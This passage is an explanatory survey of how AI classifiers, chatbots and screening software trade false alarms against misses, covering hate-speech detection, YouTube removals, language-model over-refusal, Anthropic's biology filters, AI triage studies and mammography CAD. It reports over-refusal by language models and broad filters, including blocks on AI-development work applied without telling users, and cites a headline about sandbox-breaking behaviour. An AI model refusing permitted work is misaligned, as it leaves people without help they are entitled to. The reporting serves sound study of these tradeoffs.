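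The language models were much better at negation but no better at quotation. Llama-3 missed at most 7.8% of the sentences in any hateful test. Mistral, a third model in the same study, raised fewer false alarms than Llama-3 on most of the harmless tests, but it missed 39% of the hateful sentences that contained slurs. Its fewer false alarms look more like the result of a higher threshold for flagging text than of a better ability to tell hateful text from harmless text.

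### The same test in 2026

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four recent language models from Chinese developers on HateCheck: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hateful text correctly flagged and the share of harmless text correctly allowed, was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 68.9% for Perspective.

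The change is clearest in HateCheck's 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it. Perspective got 27 of them right in 2020, and MiniMax got 146 right in 2026. On short, clear sentences, most of the gap closed in about six years. Some of that improvement may come from models training on HateCheck's sentences, which have been public for most of that time. The sentences also average only about nine words, so real posts are probably harder.

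Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about definitions. All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences. Of these, 24, such as "You are human garbage," abuse individuals or groups that HateCheck doesn't treat as protected. HateCheck labels them non-hateful because its definition of hate covers only abuse aimed at protected groups. A platform that bans harassment might want to remove them anyway.

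The remaining false alarms affect some groups more than others. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared identically worded sentences, the difference was much smaller.

Hy4 and DeepSeek also missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Both models flagged "I have so much disdain for these trans people" but not the same sentence about women, which Hy4 described as "strong personal dislike". One of the classifiers Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 had a similar weakness.

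Defining hate speech in the instructions didn't fix this. Wang and Song used HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and with it added, Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had previously caught.

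Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong. MiniMax's reported confidence was at least 90% in 84% of its errors, so reviewers who saw only the cases below 90% would miss most of them.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

What happened at YouTube in 2020 was close to a natural experiment in filtering with less human review. When COVID-19 sent many reviewers home, the company let software remove more videos without their help. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and chose too much.

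The removal figures below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the appeal figures come from MyJoyOnline. The number of reinstated videos in the first quarter is an estimate based on YouTube's usual reinstatement rate of about 25%, and the ratios are calculated from the other figures.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
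| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |
| Reinstated videos per 1,000 removals | about 7 | 14 |

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) attributes the doubling of appeals to the company's choice. Removals nearly doubled too, so the owner of a removed video was hardly more likely to appeal than before. An appeal was twice as likely to succeed, which is better evidence of extra mistakes than the number of appeals.

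The share of wrongful removals is hard to determine. It was at least 1.4%, since YouTube reinstated that share of the videos. If unappealed videos were as likely to be harmless as appealed ones, it was about 50%, or more than 5 million videos. People who know they have broken a rule are less likely to appeal, so the real figure is probably well below 50%.

This could happen even if the software got no worse. The software had already been the first to detect most of the videos that YouTube removed, and reviewers, who were a stage of the cascade, had been catching some of its mistakes until they were taken away.

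YouTube also accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, which tripled removals in those categories, according to The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020). Lower thresholds therefore caused some of the extra false alarms, along with the lack of reviewers. The figures also don't show how many harmful videos stayed up, so we can't tell what YouTube gained by accepting the extra mistakes.

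Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since gone in the opposite direction. In January 2025, it announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and that it would wait for users to report lesser violations. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its recent removals may have been mistakes. It also accepted that the new policy would miss more harmful content.

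### AI models that refuse

AI assistants make the same kind of mistake when they refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers train an assistant to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples and rewarding refusals. Many of those examples contain words like "kill" or "bomb". If the training includes few harmless requests with the same words, the assistant can do well by refusing whenever they appear. It may then refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. In that case it relies on the word "kill", as the networks that sorted cats from dogs relied on the shape of the ears.

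Two collections of harmless requests that sound alarming measure false refusals. XSTest (2024) has 250 requests written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000 in ten categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) credits XSTest with identifying "lexical overfitting", or excessive reliance on particular words, as a main cause of false refusals.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models, most of them a few years old. These are some of the results on OR-Bench:

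| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost unrelated to the rate of giving harmful answers, with a correlation of −0.03. If the models differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would have given fewer harmful answers. DeepSeek and Llama fit that pattern, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. A high rate of false refusals is therefore not simply a result of making a model safer. Other models graded the answers, and Al Hasan and Biswas found that two graders agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful, so the last column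 is less reliable.

Newer models don't always over-refuse less than older ones. On a different collection, the over-refusal rate for the Llama family rose from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the Qwen family's rate stayed low across generations. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that the goals of safety training matter more than a model's size or design.

Some of the refusals resemble the errors of a word-list filter. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

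Users might try to supply the missing context by explaining who they are, but this can lead to more refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more often when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites cybersecurity research in which stating that the user had permission also increased refusals. The models may be treating the explanation as another warning sign. Anyone can claim to be a judge, which is some reason to distrust the claim, but that doesn't explain why the claim should make a refusal more likely.

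The strongest commercial models have improved on ordinary sensitive topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different filters, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. But without a system prompt, it responded safely to 94.7% of harmful requests, down from 97.1% for Mythos 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat application, it responded safely to 99.5%.

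Progress isn't uniform even within one company. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### How quickly one company's filters improved

Separate classifiers now do much of the blocking for Anthropic's most capable models. They scan the conversation and can stop a response, and the company can measure and retrain them separately from the model. Its published figures give a rough idea of how fast false alarms can fall.

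Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says that the first version of the classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 queries. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that false alarms from its weapons classifiers had fallen tenfold since it first described them early that year, and twofold since May. They therefore fell about fivefold by May and then halved over the next four months. If the tenfold reduction applies to the original 0.38 points, the classifiers were wrongly blocking about one harmless query in 2,600 by September, but Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently.

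False alarms returned in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. A less capable model, Claude Opus, usually answers the blocked queries instead. Anthropic said at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers saw a switch to Opus on about 8% of one set of tasks, and refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

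Two months later, an update cut the number of biology queries that went to Opus by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5.1 followed in September with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

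The 85% and 55% figures count all blocked requests, including those Anthropic wanted to block, so they aren't false-alarm rates. Anthropic says the updated biology classifier is better at telling harmless queries from risky ones and still "generally" triggers on the risky ones. But the announcement gives no miss rate, so part of the drop may come from a higher threshold for blocking.

Judging by these figures, the gap can narrow within months when a company works on it, but can widen again as soon as the company releases a more capable model and lowers the blocking threshold as a precaution. How long users face false alarms therefore depends on both how quickly classifiers improve and how dangerous the next model is.

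### Who bears the cost

The case for a blunt filter is strongest where missing one harmful request could be catastrophic. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and that harmful and beneficial requests in biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A person with bad intentions can also present their work as ordinary research. The alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while the filters improved, which would have affected everyone. With the blunt filter, a biologist whose request went to Opus still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

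A filter's average block rate can hide how unevenly it affects users. If 3% of sessions concern biology and a filter blocks all of them, it triggers in only 3% of sessions but makes the model useless for biologists. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* calls the blocks "intentionally broad" and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. The company also charges for some requests that its biology filters block.

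Opus has filters too, and they can be erratic. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a week in which Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In a later comparison, Opus 5.5 refused a question about removing human cells from patient samples so that a laboratory can identify the microbes. Opus 5 and every open model in the comparison answered it, and an expert graded the best two answers, both from open models, at 85%. This is one researcher's experience, but it suggests that a determined user could find most of the withheld information elsewhere.

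AI researchers also objected, because Fable 5 restricted some work on developing large language models, at first without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made those restrictions visible, but told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filters.

False alarms in hate speech filters harm the people the filters are supposed to protect. Röttger and colleagues point out that flagging reclaimed slurs penalises communities often targeted by abuse, and that flagging counter-speech undermines people trying to oppose hate.

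Developers can avoid blocking some harmless text by looking outside the text for the missing context. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic lets organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity apply for a version of its model with looser filters, so the company checks who is asking instead of relying on the user's claim. Anthropic also uses the type of code as a rough proxy for the user's purpose. It lets Fable 5.1 search for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often part of an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that this blocks some innocent work.

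Checking who is speaking would be much harder for a social network. To decide whether someone is using a reclaimed slur, it might need to know their race or sexuality, which many users would have good reasons not to disclose.

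## Can AI triage rank patients whose conditions are close in urgency?

A content filter makes a yes-or-no decision about each message, but an emergency department has to rank its patients, because they often arrive faster than staff can treat them. This ranking is called triage. Rating a patient as too urgent, called over-triage, takes beds and staff time from others. Rating a patient as not urgent enough, called under-triage, can delay treatment that the patient needs immediately.

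Many hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, from immediate (1) to non-urgent (5). A nurse or doctor assigns the level after a short interview, based on how ill the patient seems and how many tests and treatments they will probably need. Most patients end up in the same two levels. Ranking every patient against every other would be more useful, but clinicians don't have time. An AI model could compare them all, but this only helps if it can tell close cases apart.

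### Pairs of children

Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, tested this on the records of 228,104 past visits by children to two hospitals in Northern California. The model, GPT-5-mini, played no part in the children's care. It read parts of the doctors' notes for two children at a time and chose the more urgent one. Its answer counted as correct if staff had given the child it chose the more urgent ESI level.

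GPT-5-mini was right in 73% of the 114,052 pairs. It was right 96% of the time when one child was immediate and the other non-urgent, but only 61% of the time when one was immediate and the other emergent. In the most common pairing, urgent against less urgent, it was right 65% of the time.

The overall figure depends on the mix of patients as well as on the model. If all ten pairings had been equally common, the same model would have scored 81%. The study also left out pairs of children at the same level, because staff had not recorded which child was more urgent. With this mix of levels, about 31% of random pairs would be at the same level, and these are presumably the hardest to rank.

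### One scale for the whole table

In the pair formula, the chance of ranking two cases correctly depends on the distance between them relative to the noise. The formula can show whether easy and difficult pairs need separate explanations. The calculation below is not in the study, but it uses only the study's published accuracies.

It starts by converting the accuracy for each pair of neighbouring levels into a normal score, which is the value of D/(s√2) that would produce that accuracy:

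- Immediate against emergent: 0.61 becomes 0.28.
- Emergent against urgent: 0.78 becomes 0.77.
- Urgent against less urgent: 0.65 becomes 0.39.
- Less urgent against non-urgent: 0.70 becomes 0.52.

If all five levels lie on one scale, these distances add up. The distance from immediate to non-urgent is then 0.28 + 0.77 + 0.39 + 0.52 = 1.96, which gives an expected accuracy of Φ(1.96) = 0.975. The observed accuracy was 0.96.

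A similar method, the Bradley–Terry model, multiplies odds instead of adding normal scores. An accuracy of 0.61 means odds of 0.61 to 0.39, or 1.56. Multiplying the odds for the four neighbouring pairs gives 1.56 × 3.55 × 1.86 × 2.33 = 24, which means 24 right answers for every wrong one, or 0.960. Here are both predictions for the six pairings that the calculation didn't use as inputs:

| Pair | Adding normal scores | Multiplying odds | Observed |
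|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, urgent | 0.853 | 0.847 | 0.84 |
| Immediate, less urgent | 0.925 | 0.911 | 0.92 |
| Immediate, non-urgent | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.96 |
| Emergent, less urgent | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.88 |
| Emergent, non-urgent | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.94 |
| Urgent, non-urgent | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.81 |

No prediction is off by more than 1.5 percentage points. The odds version is slightly more accurate, but the choice of curve matters much less than the assumption of a single scale, which both versions share.

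So a single ability can explain both GPT-5-mini's success at ranking patients who differ widely in urgency and its failure at ranking those who are close. If the model had recognised critically ill children by some special cue and guessed about everyone else, its results on neighbouring pairs wouldn't have predicted its results on distant ones.

The fit describes only averages over thousands of children, and its noise includes real differences between children at the same level. A very sick child at level 3 may actually be more urgent than a mild case at level 2. For GPT-5-mini to rank immediate and emergent children correctly 90% of the time, the noise would have to fall to about 22% of its present size, and no model can remove the part that comes from those differences.

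The model's shortest distance is between the two most urgent levels, where a mistake could do the most harm. This may be partly because doctors write the notes after triage, by which time a child's condition may have changed.

### Age and outcomes

GPT-5-mini also tended to put younger children first. In comparisons of an infant with an adolescent, it was right 89% of the time when the infant was more urgent, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when the adolescent was.

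On the scale above, those two accuracies are 1.23 and 0.05. Their midpoint, 0.64, corresponds to an accuracy of 74%, close to the overall result. Being an infant rather than an adolescent therefore moves a child up by about 0.59, more than the distance between urgent and less urgent. This is a rough estimate, because the two groups of pairs may contain different mixtures of levels. But it suggests that reducing random noise wouldn't be enough, because this error is always in the same direction.

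Clinicians also tend to over-triage younger children and under-triage older ones. The ESI levels used as the correct answers probably contain some of the same bias, so Narang and colleagues think their study may understate the model's preference for younger children.

In pairs where only one child was admitted to hospital, the clinicians' ESI levels ranked that child as more urgent 91% of the time, and GPT-5-mini did so 85% of the time. The model did at least as well as the ESI levels at identifying the child who spent longer in intensive care or who died within 30 days, although the comparison of deaths covers only 217 pairs.

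Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The model read notes that doctors wrote after triage, which may contain information the triage staff didn't have. The clinicians' scores never tied, because every pair came from two different levels.

### From pairs to a queue

To order a whole waiting room, a hospital would have to combine many pair judgments, which can contradict one another. A model might put Ana before Ben, Ben before Cara, and Cara before Ana. Under the pair formula, if the model judges each pair independently and neighbouring patients are as far apart in urgency as immediate and emergent children, such a cycle occurs about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing. The rate falls to about 0.2% if neighbouring patients are as far apart as immediate and non-urgent children.

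Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for such contradictions in language models' comparisons of emergency patients and of people in need of housing. They found that a model can be consistent in one way but not in another. Llama contradicted itself least within a single run, while Qwen produced the most similar rankings from one run to the next. They recommend checking both kinds of consistency before using such a ranking. Neither check would reveal a steady bias, such as always putting the youngest child first.

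### ChatGPT Health and its critics

Many people ask a chatbot how urgently they need care before going to a hospital. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and within weeks reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health with 60 vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. They made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

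For half of the vignettes, the doctors on the team had agreed on a single correct triage level. Among these, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) and over-triaged 83 of 128 non-urgent cases (65%). It did better on cases of intermediate urgency, with 93% correct at level B and 77% at level C. In a separate test, it recognised all 128 classic emergencies, which were versions of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

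The 52% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. On ketoacidosis alone, ChatGPT Health missed 5 of 32, or 16%.

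The answer format matters too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five other models an asthma case of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. The count rose from 4 to 25 for GPT-5.2 and from 6 to 25 for Gemini 3 Flash, while two Claude models recommended the emergency department every time in both formats.

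Free text doesn't always give the fairer result, because the effect reversed on the original vignettes. With the original instructions, six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes 17% of the time. When the vignettes were rewritten to sound more like a patient, the rate was 50% if the models replied in their own words and 21% if they replied with a single letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but they now say this doesn't hold in general.

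The trouble is partly that the four-letter scale has no category for some sensible advice. The models often told patients to get seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a test for ketones came back high. That advice falls between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours". The AI models that graded the free-text answers put it in the less urgent category, which accounted for every free-text miss.

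Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that it triages safely. But in the original study's data, ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergency vignettes when they were presented without the added details. OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product, and that it updates the model continuously.

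I wouldn't use 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. The contrast between its perfect score on classic emergencies and its failures on asthma is more informative. The asthma patient had used an inhaler four times but could still speak in full sentences, which puts the case near the boundary between the two most urgent levels, while a stroke is far from that boundary.

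A test with more emergencies gives a better idea of how often current chatbots miss them. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 written questions about respiratory problems in July 2026. Fifty of the questions called for immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of those, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

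People describing their own symptoms may get worse advice than these tests suggest. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which participants received an invented medical scenario and asked a language model what to do. The models gave accurate advice when given the scenario directly, but were much less accurate when participants supplied the information, partly because participants left things out.

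### Right order, wrong thresholds

Psychiatric cases produced nearly the opposite pattern of errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 vignettes with four levels of urgency. The chatbots missed 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). For intermediate cases, which needed an assessment within a week, they chose the right level 19.6% of the time, less than the 25% expected from random guessing. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 rated the case as more urgent than it was.

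The chatbots scored below chance on intermediate cases mainly because they set the cutoffs between urgency levels in the wrong places. They put the cases in roughly the right order but rated too many as urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a rule for each chatbot to correct its ratings. When they applied the rules to reworded messages about the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. Nobody has tested the rules on new cases.

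The share of cases a system places at exactly the right level therefore depends on where it sets its thresholds as well as on how well it tells cases apart. A cautious system, like these chatbots, will do well on emergencies and badly on intermediate cases, while one that favours the middle of the scale, like ChatGPT Health, will do the reverse. Asking which of two patients is more urgent avoids this problem because it involves no thresholds, so the study of paired children is better evidence of whether AI can rank close cases.

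The chatbots also reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 of the emergencies they missed. If they had used those ratings for abstention, which means passing doubtful cases to a person, they wouldn't have passed on any of the 23.

### Adult patients and conversations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 real patients, most of them adults, at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models assigned each patient an ESI level based on age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, and the researchers compared it with the physician's.

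They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing levels 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing levels 1 and 2. DeepSeek scored highest, at 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant lowest, at 0.176. The models generally over-triaged.

The same models also had to send each patient to the right clinic. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for ophthalmology on a measure that combines missed and wrongly assigned patients, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.19 for the shock room and 0.24 for the fast track, which take patients according to severity. Recognising an eye problem is evidently easier than judging severity, but matching patients to a clinic by body part isn't always easy, as the model scored 0.02 for orthopaedics.

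Newer models have done better on completed records. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the records of 425 real emergency patients. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. These scores don't establish that the newer models discriminate better than the models in the Greek study, because Srirag and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of patients from every level. A group with more patients at the extremes is easier to rank, as the pair formula implies.

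A completed record also includes what a nurse has already learned by asking questions. To make the task more realistic, the researchers revealed simulated nurse-patient conversations a few lines at a time. On 50 of these, the models and three clinicians could each decide when they had enough information. The clinicians' weighted kappa was between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model's was 0.295.

The models usually chose a level earlier than the clinicians did, but waiting wouldn't have helped them much, because deleting later parts of the conversation barely changed their accuracy. They relied mostly on the patient's opening complaint, and their answers clustered at levels 2 and 3. When Srirag and colleagues asked two of the models to list warning signs from the later parts, both could. The models evidently had the information but didn't use it to choose a level, much as InternVL3 failed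 to use the information about birds in its features. Turning on the larger models' reasoning modes made the results worse.

No model's advice affected a patient's care in any of these studies. There is little evidence from actual use, even for simpler tools. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies that followed real primary care patients as they used AI triage. They found four, all of which tested tools that follow fixed rules rather than language models or other systems that learn from data.

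### When the experts disagree

Almost all of these scores measure agreement with somebody's judgment, which is harder to defend as the correct answer when the distinctions are finer. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate their psychiatric vignettes. Two clinicians who rated the same vignette agreed 63% of the time, slightly more often than a clinician and a chatbot did (58%).

The clinicians agreed least about the middle levels. At least three quarters of them chose the same level for 62 of the 112 vignettes. Only 15 of those 62 were in the two middle levels, although the researchers had written half of all the vignettes to fit those levels.

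Disagreement like this among clinicians limits how well any system can score. If every vignette split clinicians 75% to 25% between two levels, two clinicians picked at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which is close to the observed figure. A chatbot that always chose the majority's level would match a random clinician 75% of the time, and no chatbot could do better.

The same applies to pairs of patients. Suppose triage staff put one in five pairs of immediate and emergent children in the wrong order, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. A perfect model would score 80% against their labels. A model that ordered 70% of pairs correctly would score 62%, about what GPT-5-mini scored. The one-in-five figure is invented, but some of the apparent failure on close pairs probably comes from errors in the labels.

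Fraile Navarro and colleagues found signs of this in the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked a clinician to review a small sample of the other models' answers, chosen to include difficult ones. For 15 disputed answers, the level the clinician considered appropriate fell within the original study's accepted range only 6 times. The clinician also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. This was one person's opinion, whereas the three doctors who set the original labels had agreed closely with one another. But those three belonged to the same research team and used the same guidelines, which made them more likely to agree than three strangers would be.

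Expert disagreement doesn't explain every poor result. The three clinicians in Srirag and colleagues' study matched the reference levels almost perfectly on the same conversations that the models handled poorly. Software generated those conversations from records with a known ESI level, which may have made the level easier to recognise, but the models had the same advantage.

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by checking what happened to patients afterwards, as Narang and colleagues did with intensive care and deaths. But a child may recover because staff treated them at once, and the record will then make the case look less urgent than it was. Outcomes also don't show which child in a pair should have been seen first if both go home the same evening.

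## How long did breast-screening software take to stop adding false alarms?

Accuracy is easier to check in breast screening than in triage, because a cancer that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) misses is usually found later. American hospitals have used software to help read mammograms since 1998, long enough to date the gap between the crude and discriminating versions. The early products led to more false alarms without clearly finding more cancers. The randomised trial that showed better detection without more false alarms screened its participants in 2021 and 2022, and its results on missed cancers were published in January 2026.

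### Thousands of marks

The early software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram and left the radiologist to decide what they were. *Expanding Horizons* gives the example of calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. A programmer had to define their shape and brightness before the program could look for them. Many products also learned from examples how to classify what they had measured, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, but people still designed the features.

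The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CAD product, ImageChecker, in 1998. A radiologist would read the mammogram as usual, then switch on ImageChecker and look again at the spots it had marked (FDA, 1998). In studies by the manufacturer, this raised the number of cancers found from about 80 in 100 to almost 88.

The FDA estimated that radiologists had overlooked about half of the cancers they missed, while the other half looked benign. Marking a spot helps with the overlooked cancers, but catching the others requires judging better what the spot is, which is the discriminating capability that CAD lacked.

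The software left radiologists to pick out a few useful marks from many false ones. A rival product, MammoReader, marked 89% of cancers in one test but also put an average of 3.3 false marks on each set of mammograms from a woman without cancer, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *SECOND LOOK*. If 1,000 women are screened, five have cancer, and the radiologist finds four of those cancers unaided, the software adds about 3,300 false marks and at most one that points to the missed cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

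The rules for using CAD made extra false alarms almost unavoidable. Radiologists were not supposed to dismiss a spot they already found suspicious just because the software hadn't marked it. Its marks could therefore lead to more recalls, in which a woman comes back for more tests, but not fewer. When ten radiologists tried MammoReader, their recall rate rose from 15.1% to 18.1%. The FDA's summary says the rate "is necessarily increased" and describes the increase as acceptable.

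Some early results made the extra cancers found seem worth the extra false alarms. In the study with the rejected marks, recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7% and radiologists found 19.5% more cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reported less encouraging results in 2003. Nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers were found only after a negative screening. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, d′, a measure of how well the radiologists told the two groups apart, was about 0.5 both with and without CAD, so the software had the same effect as telling them to be more suspicious.

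### Payment before proof

Few radiologists used CAD at first. Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65, then began paying extra for mammograms read with it. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes a dramatic increase in CAD use to this payment. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

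Two large studies examined CAD in ordinary practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues followed 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues compared digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read with and without CAD from 2003 to 2009. The first two columns of figures below come from the seven facilities in Fenton's study, and the last two from Lehman's. The d′ values are calculated from the published percentages.

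| | Before CAD, 1998–2002 | After CAD, 1998–2002 | Without CAD, 2003–2009 | With CAD, 2003–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | – | – |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 | 3.05 | 2.91 |
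| In situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

In the earlier period, CAD again worked like a lower threshold. Recalls rose by nearly a third and biopsies by a fifth, while the rise in sensitivity was small enough to be chance. An analysis of all 43 facilities, which adjusted for differences between patients and between radiologists, found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD. The estimated chance that a radiologist would rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a cancer-free one was 92% without CAD and 87% with it.

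*Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a release from the US National Institutes of Health, gives the researchers' estimate that CAD led to 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer it found. Those ratios are uncertain because the study couldn't establish that CAD found any additional cancers.

In Lehman's study, CAD didn't add false alarms, so in one sense the software had stopped doing so within about a decade of its approval. But it didn't find more cancers either, and radiologists who ignored every mark would have produced the same result. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this comparison, but the radiologists may have trusted the software when it left a spot unmarked. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*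 describes a 2011 study by Fenton's group in which CAD still increased recalls without increasing sensitivity.

A useful end date for the gap therefore has to require both more cancers found and no more false alarms.

### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that met both conditions. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

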